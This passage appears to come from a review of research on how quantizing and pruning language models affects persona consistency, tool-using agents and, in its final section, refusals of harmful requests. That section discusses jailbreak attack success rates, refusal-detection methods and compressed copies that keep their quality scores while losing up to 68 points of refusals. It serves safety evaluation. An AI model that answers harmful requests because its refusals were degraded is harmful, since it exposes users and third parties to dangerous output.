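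Each model first answered a 44-item questionnaire and wrote a personal story without naming its traits. The two models then exchanged stories, and the researchers prompted them to collaborate on the next one. The models repeated this for 20 turns, answering the questionnaire again at each turn. The researchers ran every experiment 15 times. They also measured how well a linear model could distinguish the personalities using LIWC or embedding features, and how strongly those features correlated with each model's first questionnaire scores.

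Over 20 turns, the questionnaire scores of models assigned opposite personalities converged, and their stories became harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that quantization "invariably" reduces personality consistency, especially at 4 bits.

Their results only weakly support this conclusion, because the 16-bit models drifted too. For Gemma 2, the correlation between personality and writing dropped clearly at all three precisions. For Llama 3, it dropped at 16 bits and at Q4_0 but much less at Q8_0, so the 8-bit model appeared to keep its persona better than the 16-bit original. The paper suggests that Q8_0 may have some inherent stability. Noise is a more likely explanation, since Q8_0 changes a model's outputs very little in other tests. If noise can produce a difference that large, the other differences between precisions are hard to interpret. The paper does not report how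 much more the correlation dropped in the quantized models than in the 16-bit ones.

The plotted correlations are also hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled them so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest 1. A fall from 0.52 to 0.50 could appear as a fall from 1 to 0.

The task encourages drift. Each model reads a story by a model with the opposite personality and then has to write the next story with that model, so one that follows the instruction well should produce a story that shows some of both personalities. Drift here therefore partly measures cooperation. A person chatting with a role-playing model puts much less pressure on the persona.

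The study's remedy, Think2, adds a sentence to each story request telling the model to "think twice what is your personality" before it writes. The sentence directs the model back to the system prompt at every turn without repeating the traits. With Think2, Gemma 2's opposite personalities were still distinct after 20 turns, and their writing was still easy to tell apart. Llama 3 also improved considerably. Mistral improved less, and Gemma 7B did poorly with or without the reminder. For local use, Wang and colleagues recommend Think2 with Gemma 2 at Q4_0 or Llama 3 at Q8_0. The reminder also helped 16-bit models, so it appears to counter ordinary drift rather than damage specific to quantization.

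### Role-play after quantization and pruning

ACE-Compression, the study by Ning and colleagues that also compared exam knowledge with knowledge of characters, compares compressed models with their parents more clearly. The researchers took the same six chat models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, quantized them to 4 bits with bitsandbytes, AWQ and GPTQ, and removed half their weights with SparseGPT, either anywhere or in the 2:4 pattern. Counting the parents, they had more than 35 versions. Ten tests covered four areas: following instructions and solving problems, knowledge and truthfulness, social understanding, and persona.

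For role-play they used CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 1,785 dialogues of several turns, in which a trained scoring model rates qualities such as consistency and fluency. Across all the compressed copies, multi-turn consistency had an average retention of 0.89, and fluency 0.91. In the pruned copies alone, the figures were 0.77 and 0.81. Separating the methods shows that nearly all the damage came from pruning:

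| Average retention | 4-bit quantization | 50% pruned anywhere | 2:4 pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn consistency | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Behaving like the character | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Variety of expression | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Fluency | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Ning and colleagues describe this as a flattening of the role, in which the model keeps the character's identity but portrays it less vividly. Knowledge about the character did hold up somewhat better under pruning, with retention between 0.81 and 0.88. But consistency fell only 3 to 5 points further than fluency, so most of the loss probably reflects worse writing in general. The compression methods differed in a similar way on tests of social understanding. On questions about what a speaker was hinting at, 4-bit copies kept 94 to 99 percent of the original models' scores, while 2:4 copies kept 57 percent.

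The AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-32B was an exception among the quantized models. It scored slightly higher than its parent for consistency and about 10 percent higher for human-likeness, but its score for communication skills fell from 3.61 to 2.48. An average over all the role-play measures would have hidden most of this change. CharacterEval gives a single consistency score for each model, so it can't show whether a copy falls further behind its parent as a dialogue goes on.

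### Questionnaires after compression

Ning and colleagues also gave the models PsychoBench, a collection of 13 psychological scales, and compared each compressed model's profile with the original's. Pruning changed the profiles more than quantization did on average, but some quantized models also changed greatly. Quantizing Llama-3.1-70B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes raised its psychopathy score from 2.8 to 7.5 and its score for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, from 2.0 to 7.4.

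These figures don't show that the copy became manipulative. Changes in questionnaire scores did not match changes in role-play quality. The same model's GPTQ copy moved from 2.0 to 4.5 on Machiavellianism, with a standard deviation of 2.8, but kept 99 percent of its consistency score on CharacterEval. The copy with half its weights removed by unstructured pruning moved less on Machiavellianism, to 2.8, but kept only 91 percent of its consistency score.

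The parent models themselves often lacked a stable profile. On a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types, five of the six parents came out as one type in ten runs and a different type in the other ten. The sixth, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the same type every time. Qwen2.5-14B's two types were opposites on all four of the main dimensions. Five exact ten–ten splits would be very unlikely if the runs were independent, so each model's 20 results may amount to little more than two separate trials. If a parent has no stable profile, its compressed copy can hardly drift from it. PsychoBench also measures how a model describes itself by default, not whether it can keep an assigned persona.

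In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how compression affects a model's personality, using the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices, such as extraversion or introversion. They gave its 60 statements to six models with 7 to 72 billion weights, at 16, 4 and 2 bits. To remove randomness, they took the most probable of seven answer options for each statement. With no assigned persona, 19 of the 24 versions scored as ENFJ, a warm and outgoing type that resembles the usual manner of an AI assistant.

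They then told each model to answer as each of the 16 types in turn. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's result matched the assigned type, and how often it matched the parent's result for the same prompt.

| Version | Matched the assigned type | Matched the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit parent | 7 of 16 | – |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 2-bit | 5 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

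The 4-bit copies followed the prompt at least as well as the original model, and the 2-bit copy did somewhat worse. With only 16 prompts, a difference of one or two prompts is too small to mean much. All four versions had trouble with introverted types and often answered as extroverts.

At 16 bits, the largest models tested as ENFJ whatever personality type the prompt assigned, and quantization made them more likely to adopt the assigned type. Fu and colleagues describe the 16-bit models' behaviour as robustness, but it is a failure for someone who wants the model to play a part. Because a compressed model can differ from its parent and follow its persona better, a persona study should compare it with both the parent and the assigned persona. The study used single questions, so it did not measure drift over a conversation.

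### Pruning around one persona

The damage from pruning depends partly on what the method tries to preserve. *Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026) prunes a model to play a single character. It starts with ordinary instructions and keeps the 40 percent for which the persona most changes the model's activations. "Describe how the stock market works" suits a financial analyst, for instance, better than a request for a story about a lost bird. A larger model then rewrites the answers to these instructions in the character's voice. The method learns which neurons it can remove from the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, while the model still predicts those answers. It leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

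The researchers compared Persona-Pruner with general-purpose pruning methods that kept at least as many weights. GPT-4o-mini rated role-play from 0 to 100 on RoleBench, a set of questions for well-known characters. PIQA tests physical common sense with two-choice questions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with no training after pruning. The percentages are the share of feed-forward neurons that Persona-Pruner removed.

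| Method | Role-play, 25% | Role-play, 50% | PIQA, 25% | PIQA, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned parent | 88.8 | 88.8 | 81 | 81 |
| LLM-Pruner | 48.0 | 20.5 | 78 | 72 |
| Removing whole blocks | 33.6 | 1.2 | 77 | 67 |
| Persona-Pruner | 82.6 | 67.9 | 75 | 68 |

At the 25 percent level, the model pruned with LLM-Pruner kept nearly all of its PIQA score but little more than half of its role-play score. The tests explain part of this gap, because guessing earns 50 percent on PIQA, while role-play requires the model to write. Some replies also broke character. A smaller model pruned with LLM-Pruner, assigned the persona of a South American student of human rights law, introduced itself as a "food enthusiast" when the user asked for a recipe.

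Kim and colleagues also isolated the effect of the sample text by running their own method on Llama-3.2-3B at 25 percent, with and without the persona-specific text. With ordinary instructions and answers as the sample text, the pruned model scored 32.5 for role-play on a second test built from everyday requests. Rewriting the answers in character raised this to 78.8, and also selecting the instructions raised it to 80.2, compared with 84.9 for the unpruned model. PIQA scores stayed between 69 and 74 percent throughout. The model could therefore still play the character after losing a quarter of these neurons, provided that persona-specific text was used to choose which ones to delete. But learning what to delete is a form of training, so the text may also have taught the model to sound more like the character.

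Persona-Pruner's advantage is less clear when the researchers trained the models further after pruning. They trained Persona-Pruner's models on in-character answers but trained the other methods' models on general instructions, which would tend to pull a model back towards its default voice. LLM-Pruner's RoleBench score for the 8B model fell from 48.0 to 33.4 after this training.

Fifty people also ranked the pruned models' role-play, and their rankings agreed well with those of two model judges. In ten-turn conversations with GPT-4o, models pruned by the general-purpose methods tended to match their persona less over time, while those made by Persona-Pruner stayed steadier. This suggests that ordinary pruning can weaken a persona over a conversation as well as in a single reply, although ten turns is short compared with the 100 rounds over which uncompressed models drift.

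## What happens when a compressed model acts through tools?

A model that controls other software may act on a mistake, for example by cancelling the wrong order, while a chat model would only give a bad reply. In published tests, 4-bit versions usually complete about as many tasks as the original models, although some make many more failed attempts along the way. Versions at 3 bits and below often fail to complete the tasks.

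An agent is a model connected to tools, which are functions in other software, such as one that looks up a customer's account. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details it needs in a fixed format. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Compression can lead the model to pick the wrong tool, supply the wrong details or break the format. But the model sees the error messages and can try again, which a test of single answers doesn't allow.

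### A customer with a broken phone

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that serves a customer, played by another language model, over many turns. The agent gets a company's rules and tools for using the company's database. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has 30 tools that represent phone functions, such as switching off airplane mode. None of the agent's 13 tools operate the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

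A program checks at the end whether the phone works, so no judge has to rate the conversation. The simulated customer also makes mistakes, so some failures are not the agent's fault. Barres and colleagues put the simulated customer's error rate in telecom at 16 percent, including 6 percent they class as critical.

### The same score with more wrong calls

The most detailed study of quantized agents on this benchmark is *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (July 2026). Jang and colleagues tested two model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, each in an ordinary and a mixture-of-experts version, on retail and telecom tasks. They also tested two Qwen 3.5 models on telecom tasks, for a total of ten combinations of model and task area. They ran each model with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit (AWQ) weights, and kept activations and the KV cache at 16 bits. A 16-bit Qwen-3.6-27B always played the customer, so only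 the agent's precision changed.

Each condition had 456 episodes, or complete conversations, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Attempts at the same hard task tend to fail together, so 456 episodes carry less information than 456 different tasks would. Jang and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random, keeping each task's four attempts together.

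None of the ten final scores changed significantly at 4 bits. The table shows the telecom results, with the share of the agent's calls that named a tool not on its own list.

| Telecom agent | Score, 16-bit (%) | Score, 4-bit (%) | Wrong-tool calls, 16-bit (%) | Wrong-tool calls, 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.51 | 38.26 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.26 | 23.05 |
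| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The rise in wrong calls was significant for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B, but only Gemma's was large. Its 4-bit copy made 1,646 wrong calls, compared with 649 for the parent. The 8-bit copy's rate of wrong calls was 17.0 percent, slightly below the parent's, so the damage appeared between 8 and 4 bits.

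Nearly all of what Jang and colleagues call tool-name hallucinations were names of real tools on the customer's side, which the agent called because it was trying to operate the phone itself. Quantized code models, by contrast, name software packages that don't exist. Quantization added almost no new mistakes, since only 3 of the 1,646 calls (0.18 percent) named a tool that the parent had never wrongly called.

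In one task, a customer travelling in France could not send picture messages. The 4-bit agent called the customer's tool `can_send_mms`, got a "no such tool" error, and repeated the call three times. After the customer ran some checks, the agent correctly identified a slow 2G setting as the cause and explained how to change it. It then called another of the customer's tools six times, reaching ten errors, which ended the episode with a score of zero. The parent model asked the customer to run the checks and solved the task.

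Jang and colleagues attribute the 4-bit agent's failure to its wrong tool calls. But in the transcript they print, the agent never turns on roaming for the customer's line, which the parent model did early on, so it may also have missed part of the repair.

### How a budget of ten errors hides the damage

In these runs, the benchmark ended an episode after ten failed calls. The 4-bit Gemma averaged 3.64 failed calls per episode and its parent model averaged 1.45, so most episodes stayed well within the limit. Each version succeeded in 55 percent of its episodes that had at least one failed call.

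To see what a stricter limit would do, Jang and colleagues recalculated the score for a budget of $K$ errors:

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{episodes solved with at most } K \text{ failed calls}}{\text{all episodes}}.$$

The parent's lead over the copy was 1.3 points at the usual budget of ten, 7.5 points at five and 16.7 points at two. When the budget was cut from ten to two, the parent lost about 10 points and the copy about 25. In the other combinations, the gap widened by at most 0.2 points, as expected if the usual budget masked damage only where quantization had added many errors.

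These are projections from finished episodes, and Jang and colleagues say that running the agents under a tighter limit would be the decisive test. The budget also doesn't explain all of the flat score. The 4-bit copy used up its ten errors in 46 episodes, compared with 5 for the parent, and all 46 scored zero. Since the overall score fell by only 1.3 points, the agent would probably have failed many of those episodes anyway.

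The projection matters most for services where a wrong call costs money or can't be undone. Software can also block many wrong calls before they run. Jang and colleagues tested this by checking each call against the tool list and asking the agent to correct any bad call, up to three times. The 4-bit Gemma's wrong-tool rate fell from 38.3 to 2.9 percent, and its score rose by 5.9 points to 71.3 percent.

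The evidence that this repair raises scores is weaker than the evidence that it removes wrong calls. The score gain was the only significant one in 15 tests (five models at three precisions), with a p-value of 0.017. If the repair had no effect on scores and the tests were independent, at least one result that strong would appear about 23 percent of the time. The parent's score also rose by 2.2 points, and the difference between the two gains was not significant.

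### Do close decisions explain the wrong calls?

Jang and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin account, in which quantization mainly changes decisions that were already close. If this is right, a quantized agent should repeat its parent's mistakes more often instead of making new ones. Gemma-4-31B fits this prediction well, with a correlation of 0.97 between how often the original and quantized versions called each wrong tool.

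The account also predicts that quantization will do more damage to models that make more errors at 16 bits, but the evidence is mixed. The two Gemma models started with almost the same rate of wrong calls, but quantization nearly doubled it in one and barely changed it in the other. Qwen-3.5-27B started at 0.26 percent and got worse, while the 9B model started at 0.61 percent and did not. Jang and colleagues conclude that an existing weakness is necessary for large damage but not sufficient.

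In Gemma-4-31B, the rate of wrong calls rose by about 17.6 points whether the parent had made few or many wrong calls on a task. If the parent's errors indicate how many close decisions a task contains, the rise should have been larger on tasks with more errors. Random variation in the parent's rates could have hidden this trend, because it makes high starting rates appear to rise less.

Jang and colleagues' formula also doesn't support their claim that the added errors peak where two options are almost tied. Unbiased noise corrects as many tied decisions as it spoils, so the formula gives no increase at an exact tie. The increase is largest where the parent model chooses correctly by a small margin. Their explanation therefore works only if Gemma makes many such decisions or the noise is biased towards the customer's tools. The logs contain no token probabilities with which to test either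 possibility.

Repetition may also account for part of the rise, because the count includes every repeat of a failed call. In the picture-message episode, two wrong tool choices produced all ten errors.

### Does the damage grow during the run?

Jang and colleagues tested whether the 4-bit agent falls further behind its parent as an episode goes on, as it should if quantization errors build up steadily. They grouped Gemma-4-31B's telecom calls by their position in the run, which typically lasted about 16 agent turns. The 4-bit copy's rate of wrong calls was 1.3 to 2.0 times the parent's at every position, with no steady rise. Both rates started near zero, peaked in the middle and then declined.

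Grouping calls by the length of the text so far gave similar results. In the quarter of calls with the longest text, the parent's rate fell from 34.5 to 27.2 percent and the copy's from 61.8 to 41.9 percent, so the gap shrank from about 27 points to about 15.

This is the best available evidence against a steady build-up of damage in a model with quantized weights, and it covers many more turns than MT-Bench does. However, the ten-error limit ended the worst episodes early, and more of those came from the 4-bit copy, which could hide some build-up. The test also can't show whether the agent contradicted itself or forgot facts, because it counts only wrong tool calls.

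It also covers only Gemma-4-31B, the one strongly damaged case. The 4-bit recipes also differed between families, with weights in groups of 32 for Gemma and 128 for Qwen. Smaller groups usually preserve more accuracy, so group size is unlikely to explain why Gemma did worse, but using the same recipe for both would rule it out.

### What it takes to show that two agents are equally good

McNemar's test can't show that two scores are equal, but an equivalence test can show that they differ by less than some margin $m$. The starting assumption is that they differ by at least $m$, and the test rejects it if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

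Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of paired results needed for an 80 percent chance of passing when the true difference is zero:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of results that flip. With 9.5 percent flips, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 1,470 questions. If a fifth of an agent's results flip, it takes about 3,100 independent pairs. A margin of 7.5 points requires only 220.

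Jang and colleagues used that 7.5-point margin, and seven of their ten combinations passed, including Gemma-4-31B in telecom. Passing doesn't by itself rule out a loss of 5 points. Still, they stated a margin, whereas Singh looked at 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its parent and found no margin set in advance for any of them.

Researchers also need to know how much scores vary without compression. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Scores varied even with greedy decoding, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. In Jang and colleagues' study, repeating one 456-episode run changed the score by about 1.5 points.

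The amount of noise can depend on precision. *Flat Score* used one serving program, but many people run GGUF files in llama.cpp. By default, llama.cpp reuses the KV cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that turning this reuse on or off changed what Qwen2.5-7B wrote in 37.4 percent of tool-use episodes at 16 bits and 82.5 percent at 4 bits. Running the 4-bit weights through 16-bit routines removed most of the increase, so it came mainly from the software's low-precision arithmetic rather than the rounded weights. A study therefore needs repeated runs of both the parent and the copy.

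For single tool calls, results vary less between reruns. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), results differed across ten runs with greedy decoding on at most 4 of 150 items per model. Harmless changes to the prompt, such as adding a line that tells the model to use its tools, also changed some results. The paper reports that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but this compares variation in single items with variation in average scores. Its figures imply that two wordings typically gave different results on 1 to 3 percent of items.

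Error rates for each type of failure can reveal changes that don't show in the final score, but they need clear definitions. Gemma's wrong calls doubled as a share of all calls, but their number rose 2.5-fold because the compressed copy also made more calls. One mistake can also fit several categories. An agent that puts a tool's name in the wrong field both breaks the format and fails to make the required call.

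### What one decision is worth

In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decisions changed by compression make an agent fail. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on τ²-bench, using simulated 4-bit rounding. At the first step where the uncompressed parent would have used a tool differently, they inserted the parent's action and then let the 4-bit copy continue.

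Inserting the parent's action changed the outcome of 15.5 to 20.9 percent of runs, but it turned about as many successes into failures as failures into successes. On a separate set of 34 telecom tasks, it caused more failures than successes. Inserting the action of a second 4-bit copy, made with a different calibration sample, changed about as many outcomes as inserting the parent's. Many of the changes therefore reflected the task's sensitivity to small differences rather than the agent's need for more precise weights.

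Lyu and colleagues also found that decisions with small margins were more likely than randomly chosen ones to affect the outcome, as the margin account predicts. But a small margin didn't reliably show whether the parent's action would help or harm.

The result was different for an 8-billion-weight model rounded to 3 bits. Replacing one action made almost no difference, but letting the parent model take over completely raised success by 18.4 points on the runs where the two had diverged. At that precision, the damage seems to come from many later decisions rather than a single step. This part of the study was exploratory and small.

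### Recovering from a tool that fails

Tools sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the model, and a good agent should try again. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, October 2026) compared Q8_0 and Q4_K_M copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 order-management tasks. One tool call in each run failed, but the same call worked if the agent repeated it.

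Neither precision was consistently better at recovering. On tasks that both Qwen copies could complete without a fault, the 4-bit copy led by 50 points with one prompt and the 8-bit copy led by 35 with another. For Llama, the winner under a single prompt depended on the scoring:

| Llama-3.1-8B, short commands as the prompt | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy on the tasks it could do without a fault | 4-bit ahead by 17.5 points | 4-bit ahead by 42.9 |
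| Only the tasks that both could do | Equal | 4-bit ahead by 33.3 |
| All 20 tasks | 8-bit ahead by 28.3 | 4-bit ahead by 15.0 |

With lenient scoring, the first row compares different sets of tasks, because the 8-bit copy could do 19 tasks without a fault and the 4-bit copy only 10. The strict column excludes answers such as "200.0 * 0.5" where the prompt asked for a number. The 8-bit copy submitted calculations like this in 30 of its 38 successful runs, and the 4-bit copy in 3 of 20.

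Someone choosing a model to deploy would want the results over all tasks, scored by the rules that the software receiving the answers will apply. But 20 similar tasks are too few to predict how either copy would do on other kinds of tasks, and Hu did not test the 16-bit models the copies were made from.

### Agents that write code

In *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026), Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues tested agents that could run and revise their programs. They gave 115 competition problems, with three attempts at each, to three Qwen2.5-Coder models and Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-weight model built for agents. The 4-bit copies used AWQ or GPTQ.

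No quantized copy lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy after correction for the eight comparisons. This is weak evidence that quantization is harmless, because the models solved few problems to begin with. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded in 48 of 345 attempts at 16 bits and in 37 with AWQ, a drop of nearly a quarter. That drop was borderline significant (p = 0.051 with each problem treated as one unit), so the claim that quantization has a "limited effect" on every agent goes too far.

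The way the agents worked changed more clearly. At 16 bits, the smallest Qwen model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running code. With AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it. Its total barely changed, from 27 to 25, but it now depended on having a tool to check its work. Devstral tried to use the tool less often, on 42 percent of problems at 16 bits and 21 percent with GPTQ. Its failures also shifted from programs that crashed to programs that gave wrong answers or ran too long.

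### When success itself falls

*Towards Efficient Agents*, a technical report from Huawei (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, December 2025), describes severe damage at 8 bits. The success rate fell from 88.2 percent at 16 bits to 61.7 percent with 8-bit integers. Each step ran faster, but retries increased the average time to finish a task from 50 to 85 seconds.

The Huawei comparison omits the model's name, the number of tasks and error bars. The method it describes rounds the activations as well as the weights, but Llama 3.1 models lost little under the same kind of quantization, and Jang and colleagues found no significant drop in success with 8-bit weights. The Huawei result may reflect a poor implementation or an unusually sensitive model, so it is not good evidence that 8-bit agents generally fail.

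The damage from compressing a model to 4 bits may depend on the kind of task. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues found losses of 1 to 3 percent in planning workflows and using tools, but 10 to 15 percent in real-world applications.

The evidence of damage is much stronger near 2 bits. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three models on 67 weather-service tasks with mostly Polish instructions. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed.

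| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 4.5 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8 | 50.7 | 46.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 1.5 |

All three models collapsed between Q3_K_M and Q2_K, but they failed in different ways. At Q2_K, the 7B model usually took several steps before failing. The 11B model often answered immediately, and in 36 of its 64 failures it reported a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert without calling any tool. Fifteen of its answers reused the 7.5°C from an example in the instructions.

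Scoring also affected these results. An earlier version of the test marked some answers wrong because of harmless rounding in the agent's calculations, which made the collapse seem to begin between 4 and 3 bits.

Short tests can miss the damage from compressing a model to about 3 bits. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that earlier copies of Qwen3.8-27B at 3 bits or less matched the original model on competition mathematics, but solved at most 72 percent as many tasks on DeepSWE, which requires long sequences of tool calls. As in a long conversation, more steps mean more chances to fail, so this gap could appear even if the error rate didn't rise during the run.

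## Do refusals and other safety behaviours degrade in the same way?

Recalling a fact or calling a tool correctly depends on ability, whereas refusing means declining something the model may well be able to do. Compression could therefore damage refusals while leaving knowledge intact, or the reverse. In published tests, 8-bit quantization rarely changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. At 4 bits, some models refuse far fewer of these requests, some refuse more, and many hardly change. Quality scores do not reliably show which has happened.

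### How researchers score refusals

Researchers send the same harmful requests to a parent model and its compressed copy, then compare refusal rates. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of requests the model fails to refuse.

The easiest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for phrases such as "I cannot". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine terms, including "illegal" and "dangerous". This method would count a reply as a refusal even if it answered a harmful request in full and added that the activity is dangerous. It also misses refusals that use none of the listed terms.

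A judge model can read the whole reply, but it makes mistakes too. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) checked a judge against human labels, and the two agreed on 78 to 90 percent of replies, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge marked 21 percent of replies as harmful, compared with 38 percent in the human labels. Many of the disagreements involved replies that hit the length limit just as the model was starting to comply.

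The choice of scoring method can affect safety results more than compression does. Kadadekar found that phrase matching and a judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137* gives the agreement between automated safety classifiers and model judges as 0.147, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Garbled text also complicates measurement, because it is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting replies into safe, unsafe and invalid. Gemma-7B gave 93 percent safe replies at full precision. After SmoothQuant, 99.8 percent of its replies were invalid and none were safe or unsafe. Under phrase matching, the model would have appeared to refuse nothing, while a judge looking only for harmful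 content would have rated it perfectly safe.

One of the larger losses of refusal in the literature may be overstated. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. When they removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat by magnitude pruning, the attack success rate rose from 16 to 60 percent. But the pruned model also scored only 54 percent on a two-choice language test, so some of the replies counted as successful attacks may have been broken text.

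The result also depends on how many replies the researchers sample for each request. *Q-resafe* (2025) compares attack success before and after quantization, and one of its tests samples 49 replies per request under different decoding settings. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of replies, as the chance of an error does over a long conversation, so this test can reveal a small rise in failures that would barely show with one reply per request.

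### Copies that kept their quality but lost refusals

In a June 2026 study, Kadadekar tested whether good quality scores can stand in for a safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format. The six models have at most about 7 billion weights each, and the formats are GGUF, down to Q2_K, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The quality tests measured how closely the output matched reference texts in meaning and wording, and how coherent it was. The safety tests covered refusals, truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

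Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, with refusal rates down by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points on refusals while its main quality score rose by 8. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies met the definition.

| Format | Compressed copies | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, scored by a judge (points) |
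|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.36 |

The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused less often and also lost quality, so an ordinary quality check would have flagged them. Only the two copies of Qwen2.5-7B had neither problem.

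The losses of 12 to 68 points seem to have been measured by phrase matching, since the judge's largest changes are smaller. The difference affects borderline cases such as the copy flagged at Q3_K_S, where the judge's labels show no change above 8.18 points and the copy would have missed the 10-point cutoff. Kadadekar reports that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies without changing any of the classifications. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses exceed 50 points by both phrase matching and the judge's labels.

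Even the smaller losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The published changes are all multiples of 1/220, which implies that each copy was tested on about 220 prompts. If a fifth of the replies flipped, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the smallest of the nine losses is four times that.

For each model, Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the model's copies. Each of the 36 pairings was positive in some models and negative in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because unrelated measures would show mixed signs across six models about 97 percent of the time. Refusals also barely changed at the milder GGUF levels, so some of the correlations probably reflect noise. The nine copies are better evidence, because even one clear case shows that a stable quality score does not guarantee stable refusals.

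### Why did AWQ and GPTQ do worse than Q4_K_M?

Q4_K_M uses slightly more bits per weight than typical AWQ and GPTQ files, but that can hardly explain why its largest loss was 3 points and theirs was 57. Kaya compared two copies of Qwen2.5-3B that used 5.00 bits per weight. The round-to-nearest copy became 4.1 points more likely to continue a harmful reply, while the Q4_K_M copy showed no significant change.

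Calibration text is a plausible cause. AWQ and GPTQ usually use general text with few refusals, so they may treat weights that matter mainly for refusing as unimportant. Chhabra and Khalili found some support for this in pruning. They removed half of each model's weights with Wanda, calibrating on either ordinary instructions or harmful requests with refusals. On a jailbreak test, attack success against Llama-2-7B rose from 9 percent to 24 percent with the ordinary instructions and 13 percent with the refusals. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 1 percent to 13 percent with the ordinary instructions and 4 percent with the refusals. The test had only 100 requests, but attack success rose less with the refusals in both models.

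Calibration text doesn't fully explain the damage, because two studies got different results with the same model and methods. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B lost 23 and 21 points on refusals. Kaya also calibrated on general text, but found no significant change on jailbreak prompts with AWQ and 5.2 points fewer harmful answers with GPTQ. The studies used different prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how someone makes or runs a copy matters as much as which method they choose.

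The chat format may also have differed between the tests. A chat model expects special markers that show where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. If the software leaves them out, the model may continue the text instead of answering as an assistant, and it may refuse less even with intact weights. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in two other programs. The 16-bit baselines seem to belong to the GGUF set, and the paper does not report whether every program applied the same format. The 8-point rise in quality for both copies of Llama-3.2-1B also suggests that something besides rounding changed, since rounding rarely improves a model that much. Running the 16-bit parents in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ copies would test this conjecture.

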